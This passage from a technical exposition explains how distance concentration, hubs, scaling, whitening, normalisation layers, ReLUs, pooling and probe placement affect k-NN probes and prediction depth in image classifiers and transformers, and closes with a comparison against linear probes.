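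This effect is called the concentration of distances. Every query still has a nearest neighbour, but that neighbour is barely closer than the other stored points, and a little noise can change which point is nearest. Concentration also makes the choice of scale more important. If two stored points lie at distances of 360 and 361, the bound on $R/r$ no longer rules out a change in their order once the stretch exceeds 0.3%.

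*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds the same decay for normal, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data once they are standardised. Real activations depend on each other, though, and *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) shows that dependence slows the concentration. Concentration is tied more closely to the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe where the data lie, which is typically much smaller than the number of activations, as Doimo (2025) explains in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) gives this low intrinsic dimension as a possible reason why k-NN classifiers remain reasonably accurate on data with many dimensions, when full concentration would make their answers random.

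A k-NN probe only needs neighbours of the right class, not a meaningful nearest neighbour, and it can find them even when all distances are nearly equal. Suppose two classes have 25,000 stored examples each and 10,000 independent activations of variance 1, with class averages 16 apart along one direction. Two examples of the same class are typically 141.4 apart, and two of different classes 142.3. Yet about 29 of a query's 30 nearest neighbours belong to its own class. The 30 nearest of 50,000 come from the extreme low end of the distances, where a small difference in average distance strongly favours the query's own class. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues more generally that neighbour relations can remain truthful even when noise dominates the distances, so concentration alone is no reason to dismiss a probe.

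### Hubs

A more specific problem is hubs, stored examples that turn up as neighbours almost everywhere. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) count, for each point $x$, how many other points have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. The average of this count, $N_k(x)$, is always $k$. In three dimensions most points are near that average, but in many dimensions a few hubs have counts far above it while many points have counts close to zero.

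They measured this with the skewness of $N_k$, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points have very high counts. For 10,000 normally distributed points and $k = 5$, the skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.06 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. Across 50 real datasets, the rank correlation between the number of dimensions and the skewness (with $k = 10$) was 0.62. They attribute hubs to the distribution of the data in high-dimensional space, so collecting more examples won't necessarily remove them.

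Hubs arise because the average squared distance from a stored point $x$ to a random query is

$$\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2 + V,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the data and $V$ their total variance. A point near the mean thus has a head start with every query. In few dimensions this rarely matters, since most queries have close neighbours of their own. In many dimensions nothing is close, and the head start can decide.

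In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues found extreme hubs in ResNet152, a 152-layer image classifier. They searched for each image's 30 nearest neighbours among 90,000 training images, 300 from each of 300 ImageNet classes. At the end of the stage called conv3, 34 layers in, the ten most frequent images each appeared in nearly half or more of the 90,000 neighbourhoods. One appeared in 75,663, or 84%, which is about 2,500 times the average. Most of the hubs looked like simple patterns, such as dots or blobs on nearly uniform backgrounds. The intrinsic dimension also peaks at this stage.

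Doimo and colleagues studied neighbourhoods, not votes, but their result can be used to estimate the hubs' effect on a 30-neighbour probe. If each of the other nine images is in half of the neighbourhoods, the ten hubs together supply more than five of the 30 votes on average, almost regardless of what the query shows. When a probe at conv3 disagrees with the final prediction, the hubs' labels may be part of the reason.

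Hubs also occur among the representations in language models. Nielsen and colleagues ran 50,000 text fragments from each of three collections through five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, and compared the last-layer representations of the final token. They counted a fragment as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. They call these fragments nuisance hubs because they appeared in the neighbourhoods of fragments with quite different meanings.

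The models' own comparison between a context and each possible next token also produced hubs, but these were harmless because they were common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, which are often good guesses. On one collection, Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top guess was a hub and 28% of the time otherwise. Nielsen and colleagues therefore recommend looking at what the hubs are before removing them. For a k-NN probe, this means computing $N_k$ for the reference set at every layer and checking how many readouts change without the examples that have the highest $N_k$.

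### Cosine distance and whitening

Researchers often use cosine similarity in place of Euclidean distance. It compares only the directions of two vectors, and it ranks neighbours exactly as Euclidean distance does after every vector has been scaled to length 1:

$$\left\lVert \frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert} - \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} \right\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v).$$

The point (1, 2) is closer than (6, 3) to a query at (2, 1) by Euclidean distance, but (6, 3) is closer by cosine distance because it points in exactly the same direction as the query. Cosine distance ignores the length of an activation vector, so it suits a layer in which that length reflects something irrelevant, such as the contrast of a photograph.

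Cosine similarity still depends on the relative scale of the activations. For a query at (1, 1) and stored points at (1, 0) and (1, 3), the nearest neighbour by cosine is (1, 3), with a similarity of 0.89 against 0.71. Tripling the first activation in all three vectors leaves that similarity at 0.89 but raises the other to 0.95, so the first stored point becomes the nearest. Shifting all the vectors by the same amount can also change their cosine similarities, but not their Euclidean distances, so subtracting the mean beforehand can change which neighbour is nearest by cosine.

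Both weaknesses matter in transformers, where a few coordinates of the residual stream are often far larger than the rest. If one of 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and each of the others has a standard deviation of 1, that one coordinate accounts for 71% of the average squared Euclidean distance. If its value is instead always 100, it adds nothing to the Euclidean distance, but it raises the cosine similarity of two otherwise unrelated vectors from around 0 to about 0.71.

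Cosine does not reliably avoid concentration or hubs either. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* finds that cosine similarities also concentrate. Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs when they used cosine on normally distributed data, but they do not expect such data in most practical settings.

Whitening addresses scale directly. It subtracts the mean, rotates the activations to their main directions of variation and divides each direction by its standard deviation. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the representations, the squared distance becomes

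$$(h-h')^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-h').$$

An invertible affine map changes the representations from $h$ to $Ah + b$ and their covariance from $\Sigma$ to $A\Sigma A^\top$, and the two changes cancel in the whitened distance. A whitened k-NN probe therefore gives the same result after any such map, as an unpenalised linear probe can. In the first layer of the cat-and-dog network from the introduction, the probe returned "dog" because of brightness. After whitening with the covariance of the six stored images, the new photograph's nearest neighbours are cat A at 0.64, dog D at 1.42 and cat C at 1.53, so the probe returns "cat". Whitening makes the label readable one layer earlier without changing the network.

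A drawback of whitening is that it gives directions containing only noise the same weight as all others. It can fail completely if there are at least as many activations as stored examples. *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021) cites a proof that any similarity index unchanged by all invertible linear maps gives the same result for every representation with at least as many dimensions as the dataset has examples. A k-NN probe could have the equivalent problem at VGG16's first convolution, which has more activations than CIFAR-10 has training images. If the images' representations there are linearly independent, whitening places all 50,000 at exactly the same distance from one another, so no image has a nearest neighbour among the rest.

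In practice, one has to keep only the directions with the most variance, and the number kept is another setting that affects the depth. Some work on language models whitens activations this way before comparing them with centroids. A milder alternative is to divide each unit by its own standard deviation. This undoes the rescaling of single ReLU units and works at any width, but it inflates units that are almost always zero. A unit that responds to just one of 50,000 images gets a value of about 224 for that image.

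*LeJEPA* argues on theoretical grounds for equal variances. Among all distributions of representations with the same total variance, the normal distribution with equal variance in every direction gives the smallest systematic error for the fixed-radius version of the k-NN probe. This applies when the probe's labels are not known in advance. If they are known and follow the directions of largest variance, whitening can make a probe worse.

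### How many neighbours, and from which examples

A small $k$ makes the vote noisy. If 60% of the stored examples around a query are cats and the rest are dogs, a vote among 3 neighbours returns "cat" about 65% of the time, and a vote among 31 about 87%. A large $k$ includes more distant examples, where the mix of classes may be different. In the VGG16 comparison described earlier, average accuracy changed little between $k = 3$ and $k = 30$.

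The number of examples per class sets an upper limit on $k$. Doimo and colleagues set $k$ to 30, one tenth of their 300 images per class, and found the same trend across layers over a wide range of $k$. With $k = 300$, the sharp change near the end of the network was no longer clearly visible. Each image has only 299 others of its class in the set, so even with perfect clustering, at least one of its 300 neighbours must come from another class.

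Classes of unequal size bias the vote. Near a point $h$, the expected share of neighbours from class $c$ is proportional to $n_c\,p_c(h)$, where $n_c$ is the number of stored examples of the class and $p_c(h)$ is their density at that point. If there are nine times as many dogs as cats, "cat" wins only where the density of cats is more than nine times that of dogs. Inputs that the network assigns to a rare class will therefore tend to get later depths. Wilson (1972) mentions earlier work that adapted nearest-neighbour rules to samples whose class proportions differ from the true ones. Dividing each vote by $n_c$ or storing the same number of examples of each class corrects the imbalance.

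The size of the reference set matters in a less obvious way. In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved a famous guarantee for the single nearest neighbour. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve from the same representation. For two classes and an unlimited number of stored examples, the error rate $R$ of the nearest-neighbour rule satisfies

$$R^* \le R \le 2R^*(1-R^*).$$

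With unlimited examples, the nearest neighbour is almost at the same point as the query. If the chance of "cat" at that point is $\eta$, the query and its neighbour have different labels with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$, and averaging over all queries gives the upper bound. So if the best possible classifier errs on 5% of inputs, the nearest-neighbour classifier errs on at most 9.5%.

The guarantee holds however the axes are stretched, since a neighbour that lies on top of the query stays there. The scale problems in this section all come from having limited examples, and adding more helps only slowly. Halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes about $2^m$ times as many examples, where $m$ is the intrinsic dimension, or about a million times as many for $m = 20$. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* also finds that a larger database increases the contrast between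 near and far points, but very slowly when the dimension is high. For a finite set, *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* adds a further term to the upper bound.

The same reasoning applies to prediction depth when the stored examples are labelled with the network's own answers. The representation at any layer, like the pixels themselves, determines the final prediction, so $R^* = 0$ everywhere. With unlimited examples, practically every probe would agree with the final prediction, and practically every input would have a depth of 0. A late depth therefore means that the available examples were too sparse, under the chosen distance, for earlier probes to match the final prediction. An input with a depth of 8 when the reference set has 50,000 images might have a depth of 6 with five million.

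## Attaching the probe before or after activation and normalisation

The distance between two inputs can change several times within what is often called one layer. A convolution, a normalisation and a ReLU each output their own vector, and a k-NN probe can search any of them. Baldock and colleagues put a probe after every operation of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, and of two MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, networks of dense layers with ReLUs between them) trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised. The probes' accuracy zigzags through the network. It drops after each ReLU and rises again before the next.

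### What counts as a layer

For prediction depth, Baldock and colleagues chose the upper envelope. Between the input and the softmax, the probes sit at these points:

| Network | Hidden probes | Computation up to depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | After each dense layer | 3 dense layers |
| VGG16 | After each convolution | 3 convolutions |
| ResNet18 | After the first GroupNorm and after the sum that ends each block | 5 convolutions |

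In a standard ResNet18, a ReLU follows the first normalisation and each block's sum, so these probes also sit just before a ReLU.

Attaching the probe before the activation moves every ReLU from the end of one layer to the start of the next. Layer 1 of VGG16 is then only the first convolution, a weighted sum of pixels with no nonlinear step, and layer 2 is a ReLU followed by the second convolution. In ResNet18, a layer is usually a whole block with two convolutions, so the same number of layers includes more computation than in VGG16.

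Moving the probes can change an image's depth without any change to the network. Suppose the final prediction is "cat" and the probe on the pixels returns "dog". The probes after the first three convolutions all return "cat", while those after the three ReLUs return "dog", "dog" and "cat". If all later probes return "cat", the depth is 1 with probes after the convolutions and 3 with probes after the ReLUs. Combining both sets of probes would also give 3.

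The drops in probe accuracy at the ReLUs need not mean that information is lost. Each convolution after the first receives only the previous ReLU's output, yet probe accuracy rises again after the convolution.

These curves do not isolate the effect of normalisation. The VGG16 had no BatchNorm, so its zigzag comes from convolutions, ReLUs and pooling. The ResNet18 had GroupNorm, but the paper bases its choice of placement on the VGG16 and the MLPs.

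### How a ReLU changes the neighbours

Two points from different classes, (−3, 1) and (−0.1, 1), are 2.9 apart before the ReLU, but both become (0, 1) after it, so no probe placed after the ReLU can tell them apart. *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (2024) describes the same effect for whole groups of inputs. A ReLU unit outputs zero for every input on its negative side, which removes the distances between those inputs along that unit.

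A ReLU can't increase any distance, because

$$|\max(0,a) - \max(0,b)| \le |a-b|$$

for every unit. But it shrinks some distances more than others, and this can reorder the neighbours. Let the query be (1, −2), with a stored cat at (2, −2) and a stored dog at (1.2, −5). Before the ReLU the cat is closer, at 1.00 against 3.01. Afterwards the dog is closer, at 0.20 against 1.00, because the large difference between −2 and −5 no longer counts.

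The reordering could equally help a probe if the differences among negative values were unrelated to the class. How much a ReLU removes depends on how often its input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for half of all images, both values are negative in 25% of independently drawn pairs, and the unit contributes nothing to the distance between those images after the ReLU. If the input is negative for 90% of images, this happens in 81% of pairs.

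For random weights, there is an exact formula. Suppose a dense layer has infinitely many units, no offsets, and weights drawn from a distribution that looks the same in every direction. If two inputs meet at an angle $t$, the angle $t'$ between their ReLU outputs satisfies

$$\cos t' = \frac{\sin t + (\pi - t)\cos t}{\pi}.$$

*Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) gives the formula underlying how a ReLU layer with normally distributed weights changes the angle between two vectors. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher, 2017) extends it to every rotationally symmetric weight distribution. An angle of 60 degrees becomes about 52.5 degrees, and a right angle becomes about 71.4 degrees. Opposite vectors end up at a right angle, since ReLU outputs have no negative coordinates.

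The formula draws all inputs together but keeps their order. The derivative of the numerator is

$$\cos t - \cos t - (\pi - t)\sin t = -(\pi - t)\sin t,$$

which is negative for every angle between 0 and 180 degrees. A larger angle before the layer is therefore still a larger angle after it. A k-NN probe that uses cosine distance would find exactly the same neighbours, so the formula alone can't explain why accuracy drops at the ReLUs.

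With Euclidean distance, the order can change if the vectors differ in length. In units where the squared distance before the ReLU is $\lVert x - y\rVert^2$, the squared distance afterwards is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert \cos t'\right).$$

In one example, a query has length 1, a stored point A has the same direction but length 2, and a stored point B has length 1 and lies at 65 degrees to the query. Before the ReLU, A is nearer to the query, with a squared distance of 1.00 against 1.15 for B. After the ReLU, B is nearer, with 0.44 against 0.50 for A. This reversal can't happen if all vectors have the same length.

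Finite width adds noise. In a layer of 1,000 normally distributed random units, the cosine for a pair of inputs at 60 degrees has a random error of about 0.024 before the ReLU and 0.023 after it, but the gap between the cosines for 60 and 61 degrees shrinks from 0.015 to 0.010. Close neighbours therefore swap ranks more easily after the ReLU. The errors also build up over many layers. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) shows that angles shrink exponentially with depth in random ReLU networks of finite width, whereas the infinite-width calculation predicts no random variation and a much slower decline, roughly in proportion to one over the depth.

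Training can also affect whether the formula holds, because trained weights are no longer independent. *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher, 2018) proved that the formula can survive training in the middle layers of an MLP. One condition is that the coordinates of a layer's input, scaled to length 1, sum to zero in the limit. ReLU outputs can't meet this condition in general, because none of their coordinates is negative. If the sum isn't zero, how far the network can depart from the formula depends on how strongly training has correlated a unit's weights. The lower envelope in VGG16 must therefore come from some mixture of unequal lengths, finite width and trained weights, and the accuracy curves can't show how much each contributes.

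### Normalisation as a change of distance

After training, BatchNorm's shifts are the same for every input, so they cancel in the difference between two representations. With $\sigma_j$ for the stored standard deviation of channel $j$ and $\gamma_j$ for its learned scale, the squared distance between the outputs $y$ and $y'$ for inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\lVert y - y'\rVert^2 = \sum_j \frac{\gamma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2}\,(x_j - x'_j)^2.$$

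BatchNorm thus weights the squared difference in channel $j$ by $\gamma_j^2/\sigma_j^2$. If all $\gamma_j$ are equal, the probe ranks neighbours as if each channel had been divided by its standard deviation. A learned $\gamma_j$ then raises or lowers the channel's influence.

BatchNorm's shifts don't affect a probe placed between BatchNorm and the ReLU, but they do affect one placed right after the ReLU, because they determine which values the ReLU sets to zero. Leaving BatchNorm in training mode while building the reference set is an easy mistake to make. BatchNorm then uses the current batch's statistics, so a stored image's representation depends on the other images in its batch.

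BatchNorm is invertible as long as no $\gamma_j$ is zero, so it loses no information and an unpenalised linear probe can do equally well on either side of it. In practice, a trained readout's accuracy can still depend on the side. *Towards Neural Network Patching* (2018) attached small trained networks, called patches, to inner layers of existing networks. In the first layers of a ResNet, the patches averaged 49% accuracy when attached to a convolution's output, 22% after BatchNorm and 9% after the ReLU. Unlike a k-NN probe, a patch has to be trained, and the drop from 49% to 22% probably reflects how easily the patch trains. In the paper's fully connected networks, the ReLU output was the better attachment point in the early layers, and the raw output became better only after the fourth layer.

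RMSNorm changes the distance in a different way, because its scale depends on the input. Without a learned gain, and ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero, it maps a vector $x$ with $d$ activations to $\sqrt{d}\,x/\lVert x\rVert$. Every output lies on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, as *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) sets out. From the earlier identity for vectors scaled to length 1, the squared distance between two outputs is

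$$2d\,(1 - \cos(x, x')).$$

Euclidean distance after RMSNorm therefore ranks neighbours exactly as cosine distance does before it. Here is a case where this changes the nearest neighbour:

| Point | Before RMSNorm | Distance to query | After RMSNorm | Distance to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 1) | – | (1, 1) | – |
| Stored cat | (1, 0) | 1.00 | (1.41, 0) | 1.08 |
| Stored dog | (10, 10) | 12.73 | (1, 1) | 0.00 |

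With $k = 1$, the probe returns "cat" before RMSNorm and "dog" after it.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) describes as removing the component that points equally along all axes before scaling the rest to length $\sqrt{d}$. Without gain, the squared distance is again $2d(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two vectors after each has lost its mean, which equals the correlation coefficient between their activations. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) have a correlation of 1, so LayerNorm makes them identical, while RMSNorm keeps them distinct because the cosine between the original vectors is 0.95.

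*Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) notes that the small constant in the denominator keeps the output's length at or below $\sqrt{d}$, so an input whose activations are nearly all equal ends up well inside the sphere. If a layer produces many such inputs, length still somewhat affects their distances.

The learned gain multiplies each coordinate by its own $\gamma_j$, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves for both LayerNorm and RMSNorm. The outputs stay on a sphere only if all gains have the same absolute value. Otherwise the distance weights each normalised coordinate by $\gamma_j^2$ and is no longer a plain cosine distance.

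GroupNorm does to each group of channels what LayerNorm does to the whole vector. With $m$ activations per group, and again without gain,

$$\lVert y - y'\rVert^2 = 2m\sum_g (1-\rho_g),$$

where $\rho_g$ is the correlation between the two examples within group $g$. No group can contribute more than $4m$, however strong its activations were beforehand. In Baldock and colleagues' ResNet18, the probe after the first GroupNorm therefore largely ignores the overall contrast of a photograph, while a probe on the convolution just before it would not.

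Unlike BatchNorm, these three operations can lose information. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats LayerNorm as a projection that no later step can invert. If two classes differed only in the length of their vectors, no probe could separate them after RMSNorm. When a k-NN probe can no longer read a label after one of these operations, it is worth fitting a linear probe before and after the operation to see whether the information is gone or only the neighbours have changed.

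### Whether normalised features have better neighbours

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) compared several vectors from the last of a language model's 16 layers for use in nearest-neighbour prediction. Their kNN-LM stores a vector for every position in the training text, together with the word that came next. To predict a new word, it finds the 1,024 nearest stored vectors, turns their words into a probability distribution, and mixes it with the language model's own. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual next words higher probabilities. Without stored vectors, perplexity was 17.96.

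| Stored vector | Before LayerNorm | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Input to self-attention | 17.14 | 16.76 |
| Input to the feed-forward network | 17.06 | 16.06 |
| Output of the layer | 17.07 | 17.01 |

"Generalization through Memorization" uses the input to the final layer's feed-forward network, taken after LayerNorm. Normalising this vector more than doubled the improvement in perplexity, from 0.90 to 1.90, but normalising the layer's output made almost no difference. The second-last layer showed similar trends with slightly worse results.

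This evidence is weaker for probing because the kNN-LM weights each neighbour by $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the squared distance. Normalisation can therefore improve the weights without changing which neighbours the search finds. A k-NN probe gives every neighbour one vote, so it would not benefit from better weights. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) found that the scale of the distances matters a good deal in some settings, and that the original scale happened to be close to the best.

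They also trained a similar model with a perplexity of 21.75 and compared two stored vectors under Euclidean distance. Storing the normalised input to the last feed-forward network reduced perplexity to 19.17, while storing that network's output reduced it only to 20.73. They say the input works better partly because it gives a different view of the text from the output, which the model already uses. A good vector for a kNN-LM should therefore add something to the model's own prediction, but a vector used to probe where that prediction forms doesn't need to.

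Normalised features help far more in out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, flag an image as unfamiliar if its $k$-th nearest training image is too far away. They measure distance using an image classifier's last representation before the output, scaled to length 1. They report the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Scaling to length 1 reduced this share by 61.05% on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

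The cause was the length of the vectors. Familiar images tend to produce longer vectors, so even two familiar images can be far apart, while unfamiliar images can seem close to the training set. Scaling the vectors to the same length removes this distortion. But the detector uses the size of a distance, whereas a k-NN probe's vote depends only on the order of the distances, so normalisation helps the probe only where differences in length put examples of the wrong class among the nearest neighbours.

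### Training with BatchNorm and probing after it

Normalisation also changes what a network learns, which is easy to confuse with its effect on distances in a frozen network. Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with and without BatchNorm, using four random starts for each. They recorded the activations after each ReLU for 15,000 training images, averaged each channel over the image, and scaled the resulting vector to length 1.

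They used the Davies–Bouldin index to measure how well the classes clustered. For each pair of classes, the index divides the sum of their average spreads by the distance between their centroids. It then averages the highest ratio for each class, so a lower value means tighter and better separated clusters. The classes generally clustered better in the networks with BatchNorm, except in layers 11 and 12 of the VGG-16. They report VGG-16 results only from layer 6 onwards, because the earlier layers varied too much between random starts.

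The two sets of VGG-16 networks differed in more than BatchNorm. Those with BatchNorm started training with a learning rate ten times higher and classified 86.0% of the test images correctly, against 79.4% for the others. Their better clusters may simply accompany their higher accuracy. BatchNorm also had no consistent effect on the share of zeros after the ReLUs, which affects how many differences a probe can still use. It increased this share in the VGG-16 and mostly reduced it in the small network.

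Potgieter and colleagues probed both sets of networks after the ReLU, so their comparison measures the effect of training with BatchNorm. To measure the effect of probing after BatchNorm, one would probe a single trained network at both the convolution's output and the BatchNorm output, using the same images. Any difference would then come only from the weights $\gamma_j^2/\sigma_j^2$.

Even this comparison depends on how someone has stored the network. To save time, engineers often merge BatchNorm's fixed shift and scale into the preceding convolution:

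$$\gamma\,\frac{w\cdot x + b - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta = \left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,w\right)\cdot x + \left(\gamma\,\frac{b-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta\right).$$

The merged network gives the same outputs, but its convolution now outputs what BatchNorm used to. A probe placed "after the convolution" would have different neighbours in the two versions, so some images could have different depths.

### Residual streams and the blocks that add to them

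Most transformers today are pre-norm, which means that each block normalises its input before computing anything. If $h$ is the residual stream, $N$ the normalisation and $f$ the attention or feed-forward computation, then

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + f(N(h)).$$

A probe could use the stream $h$, the normalised copy $N(h)$, or the block's own output $f(N(h))$, and each could reasonably be called the layer's representation.

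The residual stream can include information that only a much later block will use. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, records the stream after every layer of four language models. A few of its coordinates are very large and would otherwise dominate every distance, so Rana whitens the 128 directions of largest variance before comparing an input with the centroids of the possible answers.

The next block receives the normalised copy of the residual stream. Distances between normalised copies no longer depend on the stream's length, so they are suitable for studying what that block has to work with. The length still matters to the network as a whole, because an addition of a given size changes the direction of a long stream less than that of a short one. Each normalisation also has its own gains, so if the readout changes from one block to the next, part of the change may come from the gains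 rather than from anything the block added.

A block's output shows what that block contributes, but it can differ greatly from the residual stream. Suppose the streams of two inputs are 10 apart, and a block adds outputs that differ by 1 in a perpendicular direction. The new distance is $\sqrt{101}$, or about 10.05. The block's output might separate the classes perfectly while barely changing which inputs are neighbours in the stream. Probing only the stream could then place the decision several blocks too late, but probing only the output could place it too early, since later blocks may not respond to such a small addition.

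The same three choices exist in residual image classifiers, where Baldock and colleagues probed the sum. In a standard ResNet18, the sum passes through a ReLU before it reaches the next block's convolutions or the skip connection around them. The probe therefore has access to negative values that later layers never receive.

### Pooling over the image and choosing a token

Flattening a convolution's output keeps the values of all channels at all positions in one long vector, so the distance compares two images position by position. Average pooling keeps only the mean of each channel. With $P$ positions, $\delta_p$ for the difference between two images at position $p$ (a vector with one entry per channel), and $\bar\delta$ for the average of these differences,

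$$\sum_p \lVert \delta_p\rVert^2 = P\,\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2 + \sum_p \lVert \delta_p - \bar\delta\rVert^2.$$

The left side is the squared distance after flattening. Pooling keeps only $\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2$ and drops the last term, which measures how the difference varies across the image.

That term can make the nearest neighbour come from the wrong class. Suppose one channel detects cat ears, and a query has the values (1, 0, 0, 0) at four positions. A stored cat with its ears one position further along has (0, 1, 0, 0), and a stored dog has (0, 0, 0, 0). After flattening, the dog is nearer, at 1.00 against 1.41. After pooling, the cat is at distance 0 and the dog at 0.25. If the classes instead differed in where the pattern appears, pooling would remove the information that distinguishes them.

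The choice between pooling a layer's output over positions and flattening it matters most in early layers. In a VGG16 for small photographs, the first convolution outputs 64 channels at 1,024 positions and the last outputs 512 channels at 4, so pooling shortens the vector by a factor of 1,024 at the first and 4 at the last. If accuracy on flattened vectors rises with depth, part of the rise may come from the network's own pooling layers, which gradually make position matter less.

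It also matters whether one pools before or after a ReLU, because averaging before it lets positive and negative responses cancel. A channel with values (3, −3) then has a mean of 0, the same as one with (0, 0), whereas after the ReLU the means are 1.5 and 0. The positions on the upper envelope found by probing after every operation may therefore no longer be highest once one pools.

The probe could also search separately at each position. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) does this to find unfamiliar objects in photographs. It compares the vector at each position with a library of vectors from training images and averages the distances to the $k$ nearest, which gives a map of scores instead of a single score. A k-NN probe could similarly produce a map of labels if the reference set had a label for each position. Copying the whole image's label to every position would label patches of sky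 "airplane" in a photograph of an airplane.

In a transformer, the corresponding choice is which token to probe. Each token has its own residual stream, and prompts differ in length, so one can't simply flatten the streams into a vector of fixed length. Rana uses the last position of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. Khandelwal and colleagues likewise use the position from which the model predicts the next word. In such models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position can draw on the entire prompt.

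A readout at the last token shows the layer at which the answer reaches that position. Information about the answer may exist at another token, such as the name of the person in the question, before attention moves it to the end. Averaging over all tokens would include that information, but in a long prompt the average would mostly reflect tokens unrelated to the answer.

### Choosing the point of attachment

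Where to attach the probe should depend on the question. To find out what information is available to the next computation, one should probe that computation's input, after any ReLU or normalisation. In a pre-norm transformer, this input is the normalised copy of the residual stream, with the gains applied. To follow how an answer builds up over the whole network, the residual stream itself is the natural choice, and one should state how its largest coordinates are handled. To find out what one block contributes, one should probe the block's output before it is added to the residual stream. To compare depths with those of Baldock and colleagues, one has to place the probes just before the ReLUs, as they did.

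If the research question does not determine whether to probe before or after the operation, it is best to report both, using the same images, reference set and $k$. Each side needs its own stack of probes, because mixing them would let a disagreement on one side override agreement on the other. The useful figures are the two average depths and the share of inputs whose depth changes. If the average depth is 4 before the ReLUs and 7 after them, "the decision forms around layer 4" describes only the placement before the ReLUs, and a reader needs both numbers to judge the claim.

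## Nearest-neighbour probes compared with linear probes

Even with a fixed distance and placement, the depth depends on the kind of probe. Linear probes are the usual alternative to k-NN probes, and the two can give very different accuracies on the same layer.

### One boundary or close neighbours

A linear probe scores each class by a weighted sum, so its boundary between any two classes is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). It succeeds when flat boundaries separate the classes, even if examples of the same class lie far apart. A k-NN probe does not need flat boundaries and classifies an input correctly when most of the input's nearest neighbours share its class.

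On two invented data sets, each probe fails where the other succeeds. The 3-NN column gives the number of points whose class matches the vote of the three other points nearest to them.

| Data set | Cats | Dogs | Best line | 3-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rows | (0, 1), (4, 1), (8, 1), (12, 1) | (2, 0), (6, 0), (10, 0), (14, 0) | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Four corners | Four points close to (0, 0), four close to (10, 10) | Four points close to (0, 10), four close to (10, 0) | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

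A horizontal line halfway between the two rows separates cats from dogs. But the cat at (4, 1) is 2.24 from the dogs at (2, 0) and (6, 0) and 4 from the nearest cats, so the dogs outvote the cats. Position along the row dominates the distances, even though it is unrelated to class. In the four corners, every point's three nearest neighbours share its corner and its class, but a line can put at most three of the four corners on the correct side.

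*How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) describes a real case that resembles the four corners. It compares a linear probe with an RBF probe, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, on networks that classify nuclear reactions recorded by a particle detector. On data from magnesium-20, the RBF probe added little, so the classes were largely linearly separable. On data from oxygen-16 and alpha particles it added more, especially after training. An RBF probe is not a k-NN probe, but the result shows that training can produce class structure that a single flat boundary misses.

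### Separating the training set after one convolution

Baldock and colleagues compared their k-NN probes with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, after the convolutions of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. Logistic regression completely separated the training set after the first convolution. They also fitted it to a random half of the data and tested it on the other half. The k-NN probes were less accurate than logistic regression until the classes were entirely clustered.

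Suppose prediction depths were computed with logistic regression probes fitted to the whole training set. If the probes from layer 1 onward all separated the training images, and the network classified those images correctly, every training image would have a depth of at most 1. A clear photograph of a frog and a mislabelled one would get the same depth. The k-NN probes improve over many layers, so they can assign different depths to different images. This makes them better for locating a change, at least among training images.

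The linear probe's perfect score may say little about the network. Suppose a layer's representations of $N$ images are linearly independent, which requires at least $N$ activations. Then for any target scores $t_1, \dots, t_N$ there are weights $w$ with

$$w \cdot h(x_i) = t_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

VGG16's first ReLU outputs more activations than CIFAR-10 has training images. A linear probe on that layer can therefore separate the training images perfectly under any labelling, including a random one, even if the network has learned nothing about the classes.

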